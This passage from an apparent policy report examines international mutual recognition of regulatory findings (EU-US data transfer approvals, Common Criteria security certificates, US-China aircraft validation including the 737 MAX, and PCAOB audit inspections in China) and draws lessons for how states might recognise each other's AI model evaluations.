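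Recognition ended abruptly in law, but the practical effects were gradual because companies could sign the contractual clauses in days. A state that stopped accepting a rival's AI evaluations would instead have to test the models itself, which takes staff and access that it may have given up when it began to rely on the rival.

### The 2023 framework and its review court

President Biden's Executive Order 14086 of October 2022 was the main US response. It limited signals intelligence, the interception of communications, to listed objectives and required it to be necessary and proportionate to them. European law uses the same terms, but US officials decide what they mean in practice. The attorney general set up the Data Protection Review Court in an accompanying regulation, and the Commission based its new decision on these changes, as eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data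 Protection* recounts. Companies still join the resulting scheme, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, by declaring that they follow its principles.

A European who suspects unlawful surveillance can complain to their national regulator, which passes the complaint to the US government. The complainant doesn't have to prove that an agency collected anything. A civil liberties officer in the US intelligence service investigates and can order a remedy. A dissatisfied complainant can appeal to the Review Court, where three judges, whom the attorney general appoints from outside the government, review the case and issue a decision that binds the agencies. A special advocate with security clearance argues the complainant's side before the judges.

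The complainant gets a standard reply saying that the judges either found no violation or ordered a remedy, without revealing which. This protects secrets, and the arrangement is still stronger than the ombudsperson because the judges can see the classified file and give orders. Its legal basis is its weakness. Despite its name, the court is a body within the Justice Department, and noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, points out in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that a president can change the executive order behind it at any moment.

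### Latombe: a ruling about July 2023

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament who also sits on France's privacy regulator, challenged the framework as a private individual in September 2023. According to Lewis Silkin's *Transatlantic trouble* (2025), Latombe asked the EU courts directly to annul the decision, whereas Schrems had gone through a national regulator. The case therefore began in the General Court, the EU's lower court, which dismissed it on 3 September 2025.

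The judges thought the Review Court was independent enough, even though the executive, not Congress, had created it. The attorney general could dismiss its members only for good cause, and neither the attorney general nor the agencies could interfere in their work. Latombe argued that an independent body should have to authorise bulk collection in advance. The judges answered that Schrems II required only review by a court afterwards, which the Review Court provided.

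The judges assessed US law as it stood in July 2023, when the Commission adopted its decision. EU Law Analysis (2025) notes that this departed from the CJEU's earlier practice of considering the situation at the time of the challenge. The type of action may explain the difference, since EU courts normally judge a request for annulment by the facts at the date of the decision. The result was still odd, because by September 2025 a new president had dismissed several of the officials meant to supervise the arrangement, and the ruling did not deal with the consequences. The judges left later changes to the Commission, which can suspend its decision.

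Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025 (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-703/25 P*, 2025). The CJEU had not ruled by late November 2026.

### The loss of the independent watchdogs

Two independent US bodies were supposed to supervise the framework. Biometric Update's *Trump's firing of FTC members puts US-EU data transfers at risks* quotes the policy analyst Berin Szóka as saying that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was to watch the government agencies and the FTC was to watch the companies. Executive Order 14086 invited the board to examine how the agencies applied the new limits and to review the complaints procedure every year.

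In January 2025 the White House removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left it with one member and no quorum. Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued, and a district court ruled for them in May. Three D.C. Circuit judges suspended that order on 1 July (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). The appeal court then paused the case pending a Supreme Court ruling on the FTC, according to Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). In mid-November 2026 James was still urging the court to protect the board (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026).

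The executive order's limits on surveillance stayed in force, but Europe lost an independent source of evidence about whether the agencies obeyed them. Similarly, if a government dismissed the inspectors who audit its AI institute but left the testing standards alone, a foreign state that checked only the standards would not notice the loss of oversight.

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners without giving a reason. A month later, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, wrote to the Commission about the ruling (Talus, 2026, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*). The Board pointed out that the adequacy decision expressly relies on the old protection against dismissal, and asked the Commission to assess closely whether the framework still works. noyb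 counted 259 references to the FTC in the decision and called on the Commission to withdraw it. An August analysis on Verfassungsblog (2026) concludes that the FTC can no longer meet the European standard of independence.

Commentators disagree about whether the ruling also undermines the Review Court. *Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress mechanism*, an opinion piece published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that it does not. A good reason to agree is that *Slaughter* concerned limits Congress had placed on the president's power of dismissal, whereas the Review Court's judges are protected by limits the executive placed on itself. Those self-imposed limits may well be constitutional, but they are also easy to remove, so noyb's point about the executive order holds whichever side is right about *Slaughter*.

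*EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that officials on both sides defended the framework at a conference in November 2026. Alex Greenstein of the US Department of Commerce saw no practical effect from the ruling, because the FTC could still enforce companies' promises and few complaints would get that far. Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said that the assessment was continuing and that the ruling chiefly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. That distinction may not help much, because the CJEU held in 2015 that self-certification is reliable only if somebody effectively detects and punishes breaches, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority to oversee data protection.

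More than 3,700 organisations were taking part that month. Schrems was preparing a new challenge based on *Slaughter* but had not filed it. Section 702 was also in dispute in the United States. Rijo (2026) reports in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* that its powers were renewed in March 2026 until March 2027, and that a surveillance court's ruling on them was still secret in late November, 72 days after its release was due. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) accuses the administration of hiding its own misuse of the powers. If that is correct, the Commission cannot see the most relevant evidence about the condition it is monitoring, much as it had only a summary when it froze Kadi's assets.

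### Does Europe ask more of foreigners than of its own members?

American critics have long complained that Europe holds US agencies to a standard that European agencies escape. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, but in Schrems II the court held that this rule protects only member states, and that the GDPR expressly requires the Commission to examine a foreign country's security laws. The court also measured US law against the EU's Charter rather than against what France or Germany allows at home. This reading of the legislation is sound, but it largely confirms the critics' claim that US and European agencies are held to different standards.

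The CJEU gave a better answer less than three months later, in cases brought by the campaign groups Privacy International and La Quadrature du Net. It held that EU law applies when a member state compels telecommunications companies to store data or hand it to security agencies. Member states may not require either generally and indiscriminately, except that they may require storage during a serious threat to national security. Section 702 also works by compelling companies, so in that respect Europe holds the United States to roughly the same standard as its own members.

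The charge of a double standard is much stronger where an agency taps a cable itself. EU law does not cover a member state's agency when it does this without involving a company. National law and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply, and in May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found faults in the British and Swedish systems, but it accepted bulk interception in principle. Much of the collection under Executive Order 12333 involves this kind of direct tapping. The CJEU judged that collection by a standard it has no power to apply to the French or German services.

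EU member states also comply unevenly with the CJEU's rulings. In April 2021, France's highest administrative court left most of the country's data retention rules in place after the CJEU's ruling. People spied on by a European agency can take their case to the European Court of Human Rights, while people spied on by an American agency cannot. This difference in remedies favors the EU, but it does not explain why the United States should face stricter limits on surveillance than EU member states.

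The United States has since added its own condition to the arrangement. Under Executive Order 14086, Europeans can use the Review Court only if the attorney general has found, among other things, that their countries' laws give Americans' data appropriate safeguards against surveillance. The attorney general made that finding for the EU in June 2023 and can withdraw it. A government that asks to see how a rival tests AI systems with military uses should expect the rival to ask for something similar in return.

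### Why the Commission kept approving

In November 2013 the Commission concluded that Safe Harbour, as it then operated, "cannot be maintained", but noted that revoking it would hurt member companies in Europe and America. The Commission chose to negotiate, and Safe Harbour was still in force when the CJEU struck it down almost two years later.

The Commission's incentives explain much of this. Revoking an approval would have imposed immediate costs on thousands of companies and started a dispute with Washington, and the Commission would have been blamed for both. Most people harmed by surveillance never learn of it. A weak approval gives companies legal certainty until a court annuls it, and then the judges take the blame. Annulment took fifteen years for Safe Harbour and four for Privacy Shield. *Equivalence as Emerging Principle of EU External Relations Law* finds that economic considerations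 undoubtedly influenced the US decisions and led the Commission to settle for guarantees that were not always strict.

The same freedom can make the Commission harsh. In 2019 it let a similar recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse, which many saw as retaliation for Switzerland's failure to ratify a wider agreement with the EU. The Commission could do this without believing that the exchanges had become less safe. With AI, rival governments would be tempted both to accept a doubtful evaluation of a model that their industries want and to reject a sound one during a trade dispute.

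American politicians had little reason to offer more. Foreigners do not vote in US elections, and issuing an executive order is faster than passing a statute. When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, it did not write the order's limits into the law, and it required more kinds of companies to help intelligence agencies.

The three approvals differed in the remedies they offered against surveillance, although noyb describes the 2023 framework as largely a copy of its predecessors. Safe Harbour offered no remedy, Privacy Shield offered an official without power, and the current framework offers judges who can give orders. The Commission also approved Safe Harbour long before anybody had read "adequate" as "essentially equivalent". Each annulment gave the Commission's negotiators a credible threat that data flows would lose their legal basis, which they could not have produced themselves. They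 used it to obtain promises from the US executive, which a later president can revoke, rather than legislation from Congress.

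## Security certificates for software and hardware: the Common Criteria

More than thirty states accept the results of each other's laboratory tests of software and hardware security. These tests are closer to an AI evaluation than the European Commission's approval of American privacy protection, for which it read laws and collected promises. The tests follow the Common Criteria, an international standard for products such as firewalls, phones and the chips in passports. Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) describes how governments merged American, Canadian and European requirements in the 1990s so that vendors would not have to satisfy each country separately.

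### What a certificate claims

The developer first writes a security target, which lists the product's security functions, the threats they address and the conditions of use. The developer can base the target on a protection profile, a set of requirements for a class of products such as network switches. A licensed laboratory, usually a private company that the developer chooses and pays, checks the product against the target. A national certification body then reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate. This body often belongs to a cybersecurity or intelligence agency. The American one, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), is part of the National Security Agency.

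Seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, describe how thoroughly the laboratory examines a product. At EAL2 it works from design documents, runs tests and searches for weaknesses that an attacker with basic skills could exploit. At EAL4 it also examines source code, and EAL7 requires formal mathematical methods in the design. A higher level means only that the laboratory has checked the developer's claims more extensively. According to Common Criteria India, the Indian scheme's website, it does not necessarily mean better security.

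A certificate may cover only narrow claims. If a firewall maker leaves remote administration out of its security target, the laboratory need not test that feature. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* states that a certificate is not an endorsement or warranty of the product by Canada's certifier or by any organisation that recognises the certificate. A foreign buyer therefore learns that one version of a product, set up in a particular way, met the listed requirements when the laboratory examined it.

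### Issuing and accepting members

Agencies from the United States, Canada, Britain, France and Germany signed the first recognition arrangement in 1998. Its successor, the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, had 36 members by August 2025, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*. Bangladesh, Ukraine and Cyprus had joined that summer, and ICCC's *Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) New Member Signing Ceremony* announced that more countries would sign in Rome in September 2026. As of March 2023, eighteen members could issue certificates, while the rest only accepted them.

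The sec-certs database *Common Criteria* held 6,995 certification records in 2026, including expired certificates. The American scheme alone covered more than 250 products in over 1,000 configurations, according to its director in *US NIAP Overview* (Rolf, 2025).

A country that wants to issue certificates has to show existing issuers how its certifier works. Experts from the existing issuers follow trial certifications, known as shadow certifications, reading the laboratory's reports and questioning the certifier about its decisions. Poland joined as an accepting member in December 2018 and became an issuer in February 2023. Experts from other members reassess each issuer about every five years.

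This peer assessment examines the certifier rather than each product, so the other members can accept hundreds of certificates without reviewing each one. Rival AI institutes could copy the method by watching each other test a model that holds no secrets. They would learn about each other's competence, but less about each other's honesty when testing a sensitive model. The checks also have to be demanding. atsec (2013), a company that runs testing laboratories, complained that the arrangement did not specify how competent certifiers and laboratories had to be or include detailed procedures for overseeing them. Members that only accept certificates are in a weaker position still, because they have no certifiers of their own and depend on the issuing members to check one another.

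The arrangement is not legally binding, and it has a national security exception. A member may decline to recognise a certificate if doing so would conflict with its laws, particularly if the product is to protect classified information. It does not have to show that the test was flawed. The exception keeps the most dangerous uses out of the arrangement from the start, which makes it easier for wary states to join. India issues certificates and Pakistan is an accepting member, so on paper Pakistan recognises Indian tests, though this does not mean that a Pakistani agency has ever relied on one for anything important.

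### Why members lowered the limit in 2014

Until 2014 members recognised each other's certificates up to EAL4. The revised arrangement, signed that July, lowered the general limit to EAL2. Recognition can still reach EAL4 if the product follows a collaborative protection profile, which governments, vendors and laboratories from several countries write together. Laboratories may test more deeply, but *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's federal cybersecurity office (BSI), explains that other members recognise the results only up to the limit. A German certificate at EAL5 may therefore count as EAL2 in Japan.

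The members had agreed on the new direction in Paris in September 2012. Common Criteria Portal's *CCRA Vision Statement* says they believed shared profiles would help produce "repeatable, comparable, effective evaluation results". The Japanese version, CCRA Management Committee's *ビジョンステートメント*, adds that they wanted to make ordinary commercial products more secure without greatly affecting price or availability. It also says that recognition should rest on a common level the profiles could achieve.

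Janine Pedersen, then NIAP's director, said in Federal News Network's *NSA revamps processes to more quickly approve commercial technology* that her agency had dropped assurance levels because they suited no technology in particular and had become "much more of a paperwork exercise than actually testing the product". Officials had also found that two laboratories could reach vastly different results on the same product, depending on what each chose to measure. Gerald Krummeck, who headed a German laboratory, inferred in atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) that some countries no longer trusted others' certificates at levels they had previously accepted.

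The United States had already acted on its own in early 2010, when NIAP announced that it would evaluate only products that followed an American protection profile or, if no such profile existed, consider products at EAL2. Route Fifty's *Changes in store for Common Criteria* (2010) called this a step back from mutual recognition. Because Pentagon rules require NIAP-approved products in certain systems, the United States could honour foreign certificates in principle and still not buy the products. An AI recognition clause could fail in the same way if it left procurement rules unchanged.

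Two members, which the vision statement does not name, objected to the EAL2 limit. Krummeck criticized the thinking behind it, arguing that products differ too much for any checklist to cover them, and that evaluators should work like judges, who may disagree but must give reasons that a higher court can examine. A reader replied that a laboratory can make even skilled work repeatable by documenting its tests well enough for another laboratory to run them. Krummeck largely agreed, but feared that officials were using a narrow idea of repeatability to justify less assurance.

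He had a commercial interest in deep evaluations, but the difficulty he described is real. Skilled evaluators find more flaws, but outsiders have trouble telling how good their work is. Fixed tests are easier to compare, though developers can more easily design products to pass them. AI institutes face much the same choice between benchmarks run under agreed settings and open-ended attempts to break a model.

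The shared profiles were slow to appear. Almost a year after the Paris meeting, atsec counted 119 protection profiles on the official site, none of them collaborative in the new sense. atsec (2012) had also warned that governments were unlikely ever to have such profiles for everything they needed to buy. Profiles of all kinds did become more common, however, and atsec's *as you like it* reports that the share of evaluations using one rose from under 5 per cent to almost 75 per cent over ten years.

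### Deeper recognition in Europe

A smaller group of European states, known as SOG-IS, kept recognising deeper tests, although it had earlier made a similar cut. BSI's *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates* shows that from 1999 the group recognised certificates from Germany, France and Britain up to EAL7. In 2010 it lowered the general limit to EAL4 and kept EAL7 only for smart cards and similar devices. According to ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, it later extended this exception to hardware with a protective casing, such as payment terminals.

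Even for smart cards, members accepted deep tests only from countries that had qualified to perform them. Germany, France, Britain and the Netherlands qualified in 2010, and Spain in 2013. Other members could issue certificates up to EAL4. The group thus decided how far to trust each certifier separately for each type of product. It could do this for smart cards because its members had worked out common methods for attacking them, so one country's deep test could be compared with another's. For AI, states might similarly accept deep evaluations of one danger, such as cyberattack, before they accepted any general verdict on a model.

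The EU has since replaced the voluntary agreement among the group's members with a binding scheme, the EUCC. Member states have been able to issue certificates under it since 27 February 2025, according to the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA, 2025). Its two levels, "substantial" and "high", depend on how skilled an attacker the laboratory assumes. Applus+ Laboratories' *EUCC vs CCRA SOGIS* equates "high" with EAL4 and above, well beyond what the worldwide arrangement generally recognises.

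*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (European Commission, 2024) also requires stricter supervision than the worldwide arrangement does. Certifiers that issue "high" certificates undergo peer assessment, and national authorities must re-examine at least 4 per cent of certificates every year, chosen by risk. If a laboratory or certifier has broken the rules, the authority identifies the certificates that may be affected and can ask another laboratory to repeat the tests. The certifier then keeps or withdraws each certificate. An AI clause could use this procedure when a testing institute is found to have made a serious mistake.

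Closer cooperation within Europe may weaken mutual recognition with other countries. The regulation provides for new recognition agreements with other countries but lets member states continue their existing arrangements only for a limited period. Eurosmart, an industry group, calls international recognition "a significant uncertainty" and wants governments to uphold the worldwide arrangement until the EU has an equivalent one.

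### Does a certificate show that a product is secure?

The oldest complaint is that the laboratories check paperwork. As Route Fifty noted in 2007, the Common Criteria require only that a product match its security target, not that it be secure. Protection profiles partly address this, because a developer that uses one cannot leave out the difficult requirements. *The Common Criteria* (Jackson, 2007) quotes a modest defence from a critic who doubted that an ideal way to evaluate products existed but considered the current system "better than nothing".

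Deep tests can fail too. In 2017 researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their colleagues showed that certified chips from the German manufacturer Infineon generated weak encryption keys, and Estonia suspended the digital certificates on about 750,000 identity cards. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French firm NinjaLab described another flaw in Infineon's security chips, which lets an attacker who has the device extract a secret key. It had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. European certifiers trust each other most on smart-card chips, and their shared methods help justify that trust. But laboratories that share methods are likely to miss the same flaws, so the 80 evaluations were much weaker evidence of security than they appeared.

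Critics also object that vendors pay the laboratories. A laboratory that fails too many products may lose customers to a more lenient one, possibly in another country, since the certificates count equally. Defenders answer that the certifier reviews every evaluation and that a careless laboratory can lose its licence. The EU scheme also requires laboratories and certifiers to operate independently of each other. The certifier's review protects better against sloppy reports than against a laboratory that has stopped looking for flaws, because a reviewer mostly sees what the laboratory wrote down. The EU's yearly sample is a better safeguard, provided that someone retests the products.

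The third criticism is that updates make certificates obsolete. When a vendor fixes a security flaw, the new version is no longer the one the laboratory tested. A customer who insists on the certified version may have to run software with a known flaw. Cisco's *CC Embrace Reform Extend* argues that even minor changes can force an expensive recertification, so often only older versions are certified. Britain's cybersecurity agency concluded that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to security. It stopped issuing certificates in 2019, citing limited demand, but continues to accept those of other members.

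NIAP's answer was to test faster. Pedersen wanted evaluations to finish as a product went on sale, and said this had happened with two Samsung phones. Another remedy is to make certificates expire sooner. In the sec-certs database, an American certificate dated 1 June 2026 for Juniper network switch software lasts two years, while a French one of the same date for identity-card software lasts five. Since 2019, the worldwide arrangement has archived certificates after five years.

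The EU scheme also limits certificates to five years, with exceptions, and requires holders to monitor and analyse new vulnerabilities. A certifier can suspend a certificate for up to 42 days while the holder deals with a problem, and the national authority can extend this to a year. In August 2025 the Commission published draft changes on certifying whole product series and on keeping assurance current as products change, according to Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2025). Such rules would matter even more for AI models, which developers may update within weeks of a test.

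### China and Russia

China and Russia both adopted the Common Criteria as national standards in the early 2000s, but neither has joined the recognition arrangement. They can test products much as its members do without accepting any of the members' results.

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires certain products to pass a test or certification before sale. These include critical network equipment, such as powerful routers, and specialised security products, such as firewalls. Bodies approved by the Chinese authorities test or certify the products against Chinese standards, and a foreign Common Criteria certificate does not replace this step. China had earlier planned to require certification of 13 kinds of security product throughout its market. The United States, the EU and Japan objected, partly because vendors feared having to show source code to Chinese laboratories.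 The rule that took effect in May 2010 covered only government purchases.

Russia has its own certification system, and its reviewers also ask for source code. Reuters reported in 2017 that Hewlett Packard Enterprise had let a Russian contractor inspect the code of ArcSight, a security product that the Pentagon used. The company said that the inspection took place under its supervision and put no customers at risk. The EU scheme can require source code too, so a request for it is not in itself suspicious. But a laboratory that reads the code closely enough to certify it may also find flaws that its government could exploit.

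Recognition would spare vendors from showing their code to a second government, but that government would then have to rely on the first one's certifier. Security researchers have linked one of China's main evaluation centres to the Ministry of State Security, the country's civilian intelligence service. The American certifier is part of the National Security Agency, also an intelligence service, and allies still accept its certificates. To issue certificates under the arrangement, China would have to let foreign experts watch its certifiers at work. Chinese experts could later help assess the American certifier.

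## Aircraft and audit inspections between the United States and China

China has not joined the Common Criteria arrangement, but its regulators work with American ones on aircraft and company audits. The two aviation authorities accept many of each other's findings. In auditing, the United States does not rely on Chinese regulators and sends its own inspectors.

### How one authority validates another's aircraft

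Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the country where a company designs an aircraft certifies the design, and the country that registers the aircraft is responsible for its safety in service. An importing country therefore needs its own approval of a foreign design. It normally validates the original certificate, which means it issues an approval based largely on the first authority's findings instead of repeating years of testing.

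The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) accept each other's aircraft certifications under an aviation safety agreement that their governments signed on 20 October 2005. The two sides took another 12 years to settle the details, according to AVweb's *US, China Move To Accept Aircraft Certification*. An older agreement already provided for reciprocal acceptance, with special requirements for American exports to China (FAA, 2010). By the time of the last negotiations, China had begun to develop its own spare-parts industry, and according to Aviation Maintenance Magazine it asked the United States to accept parts that the CAAC had approved.

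The resulting document, the FAA's *Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness* (2017), starts from a joint finding that the two certification systems are "sufficiently equivalent or compatible in structure and performance". A finding that one authority makes under the other's rules counts as though the other had made it. Each authority also accepts the other's delegation system, which lets the manufacturer's employees do some of the checking on the authority's behalf.

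The importing authority's level of review depends on the product. It accepts minor design changes and many spare parts without an application. If a change needs a new certificate but involves none of the listed "safety elements", such as a novel use of technology or an exemption from the rules, the authority approves it based on the paperwork within 35 working days. If the change involves one of these elements, the authority reviews that element. It may do a full technical review of a product that is new to it.

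As one of the safety elements, each authority keeps a list of subjects on which it wants more confidence in the other. The FAA's list for China is *Areas for Further Technical Confidence Building*. To get a subject removed, the certifying authority must produce evidence that the importing authority has found few gaps in its work. To add a subject, the importing authority must produce evidence that the gaps are increasing. Trust can therefore grow in one subject while it shrinks in another.

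The two authorities also audit a sample of past approvals, at first on paper, and may add visits if the results get worse. They must tell each other about significant changes in their legal duties, key staff and use of delegation. (A similar duty in the EU-US data arrangement would have obliged Washington to report the dismissal of its privacy watchdogs.)

The importing authority has the final say over aircraft on its own register. It may order safety measures that the certifying authority has not ordered, and it should consult that authority first but does not need its consent. Disputes go up to the heads of the two certification departments, and no court or outside panel hears them. Either side can leave on 60 days' notice, and work already done under the procedures remains valid.

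The industry analyst Richard Aboulafia, quoted in Transportation Today's *FAA, China recognize each other’s regulation systems*, thought the 2017 deal was diplomatically important because it treated Chinese officials as reliable partners. A CAAC official told China Daily that the deal would help Chinese aircraft such as the C919 airliner sell abroad. But the C919 had neither American nor European approval when it entered service in May 2023. China bought hundreds of American airliners in those years, so in practice it relied on American approvals more than the United States relied on Chinese ones.

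### Three days in March 2019

By early 2019 Chinese airlines were flying nearly a hundred Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, about a quarter of those in service. The FAA had certified the model in March 2017.

On 29 October 2018 a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA ordered new instructions for pilots in November. In December its staff estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency decided the instructions were enough while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing another 157 people and bringing the total to 346.

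The next day, 11 March, the CAAC ordered Chinese airlines to stop flying the MAX by six in the evening. It pointed out that both aircraft had been nearly new and had crashed soon after take-off. The same day, the FAA told other authorities that the model remained airworthy. The EU grounded it on 12 March, while the FAA still said it had no data to justify doing so. On 13 March, satellite tracking and evidence from the wreckage linked the two flights, and the United States grounded the MAX a few hours after Canada did.

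When the CAAC grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, it had no proof of a design fault. China and the United States were fighting a trade war, so some observers suspected a political motive. Even if they were right, the order was correct and came two days before the American one. A rule like the one for European arrest warrants, under which a general worry is not enough without evidence about the individual case, would have kept the aircraft flying. An AI clause should let a state with reasonable suspicion stop relying on the other state's evaluations when waiting could lead to deaths, and require it to produce its evidence within a fixed time after the suspension.

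### Whose finding was it?

Both crashes began with software called MCAS, which Boeing had added to make the MAX handle like older 737s. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. It used one sensor at a time, so a single false reading could trigger it repeatedly. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and some of the FAA engineers assessing its safety did not know this.

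The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing itself. About 1,500 Boeing employees acted on the agency's behalf, and a few dozen FAA staff supervised them. The FAA set up a review panel with experts from China and eight other foreign authorities. In October 2019 the panel reported that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently, and that there were signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the employees acting for the FAA. In September 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives blamed excessive delegation, conflicts of interest and FAA managers who had overruled their own experts. In January 2021 Boeing admitted in a settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

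Foreign authorities that relied on the FAA had therefore relied partly on Boeing, usually without knowing which findings were Boeing's. Under the US–China procedures, findings by delegates count the same as the authority's own, so there was no reason to ask. The equivalent in AI is a government institute reporting a result that the developer's staff produced. A recognition clause can at least require every report to name who ran each test and who only read the results.

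The House committee's findings also show the limits of the panel's remedy, closer FAA involvement. FAA experts could object only to what Boeing had told them about, and their own managers could overrule them.

### Three decisions to fly again

The FAA cleared the redesigned MAX on 18 November 2020, but the EU's aviation safety agency did its own assessment and cleared the aircraft on 27 January 2021. In April 2019 the European agency had told the FAA that, before clearing the MAX, it would need to approve the design changes itself, review other critical systems, understand the accidents and require proper pilot training. Its own pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020. It also approved a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning, which the FAA had not adopted.

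The CAAC did not clear the MAX until 2 December 2021, and Chinese airlines carried no passengers on it until January 2023. The CAAC had been the first authority to ground the aircraft and was the last of the three to clear it. Engineering explains part of the delay, but the pandemic had also left Chinese airlines with too many aircraft, and relations with Washington were poor. Outsiders cannot tell how much each cause contributed. In April 2025, during another tariff dispute, China reportedly told its airlines to stop accepting Boeing deliveries for a few weeks, but it did not suggest that the aircraft were unsafe.

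No major authority ended its aviation agreement with the United States. In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf and manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. The European agency announced that it would itself examine the critical parts of new American designs more closely, including those of Boeing's next large airliner, the 777X. Authorities continued to accept routine FAA findings but went back to making their own where lives most obviously depended on them. The validation procedures already let the importing authority choose how closely to examine a design.

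### Why China kept audit inspectors out

China at first refused to let American regulators inspect Chinese audit firms. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. These include foreign firms, because leaving them out would have opened a large loophole, according to a speech by George Botic, then the board's acting chair, published as PCAOB's *Financial Statement Auditors*. Inspectors read the auditor's work papers, which record what the auditor checked and what evidence it found, and question the staff who did the work.

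China objected on two grounds. The first was sovereignty, since the inspectors would be foreign officials exercising legal powers on Chinese soil. China's securities law, revised in 2019, bars foreign regulators from directly investigating or collecting evidence in China, and bars anyone from sending securities documents abroad without official approval. The second was secrecy, since an auditor's work papers on a state oil company or a mapping service may contain information about reserves, government contracts or the movements of millions of people. Rules from 2009 required auditors to keep such papers in mainland China and assigned most of the work of any inspection there to Chinese regulators.

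Beijing would have preferred Washington to rely on Chinese inspections, or at least to work through Chinese officials. A 2013 memorandum let the PCAOB request documents for its investigations but did not let it conduct regular inspections. Jones Day's *US and Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement on Access to Audit Materials* (2022) describes years of further negotiation. The PCAOB had some reason to want its own inspectors. Botic cited research by Phillip Lamoreaux, who found that audits tend to be better where the board's inspectors have access, even if the local regulator is good.

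### The threat of delisting

In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that employees had invented sales worth around $300 million. Support in Congress for a tougher approach was already growing, and the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act became law on 18 December 2020. It required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign authority prevented the PCAOB from fully inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row.

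The PCAOB found in December 2021 that it could not inspect audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. Counting 2021 as the first year, trading bans could begin in 2024, and a bill before Congress would have moved that to 2023. About $1.5 trillion in securities was at stake, according to Mayer Brown's *PCAOB and China Sign Agreement on Audit Firm Inspections and Investigations* (2022). The board also had to reconsider its finding by the end of 2022 (Greenberg Traurig, 2022), which gave Chinese officials a deadline.

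On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed a protocol with the China Securities Regulatory Commission and the Chinese finance ministry, along with two more detailed agreements on inspections and investigations. The PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022) sets out three conditions for complete access: the board alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, its staff would see entire work papers and could keep what they needed, and staff could interview anyone involved in the audits.

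The Chinese regulator described the deal differently. It said the Americans would obtain documents through Chinese officials, who would also take part in interviews, and that each side could inspect firms in the other's territory. The two versions are compatible if the Chinese officials only pass on documents and attend the interviews. Because neither government published the text, each could present it at home as a success, but outsiders could judge it only by what happened next. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, had said from the start that the board would have to test the agreement before deciding anything, and the PCAOB called it a "first step" (PCAOB, 2022).

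### Seven of eight audits

Two teams of inspectors tested the agreement in Hong Kong that autumn, spending about seven weeks in the offices of PwC and KPMG. Yiu reports in *US regulators complete inspection of US-listed Chinese firms’ audit records* that Beijing let audit records leave the mainland for inspection for the first time. Soon after the inspectors arrived, Williams warned that anything less than complete access would break the agreement, according to Accounting Today's *Top PCAOB audit watchdog issues fresh warning on China inspections*.

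On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB determined that it had complete access and withdrew its 2021 findings. National Law Review's *PCAOB Confirms Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Auditing Firms* reports the SEC chair's warning that access had to continue in 2023 and beyond. Two weeks later Congress cut the period before a trading ban from three years to two.

The results came out in May 2023. Seven of the eight audits had unacceptable deficiencies, Nicodemus reports. These were all four of the audits inspected at KPMG's mainland firm and three of the four at PwC in Hong Kong. According to Prentice and Price, the firms had not gathered enough evidence to support the companies' accounts. The two firms held 40 per cent of the market for auditing such companies among mainland and Hong Kong auditors. CFO Dive quotes Williams as saying that high deficiency rates were "not unexpected"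 in a first inspection.

For comparison, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) gives a rate of 26 per cent for inspected audits by the four largest firms in the 2022 and 2023 inspection cycles. Eight audits are too few for a precise comparison, especially because inspectors tend to choose risky ones. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that standards had fallen because of the years without inspections.

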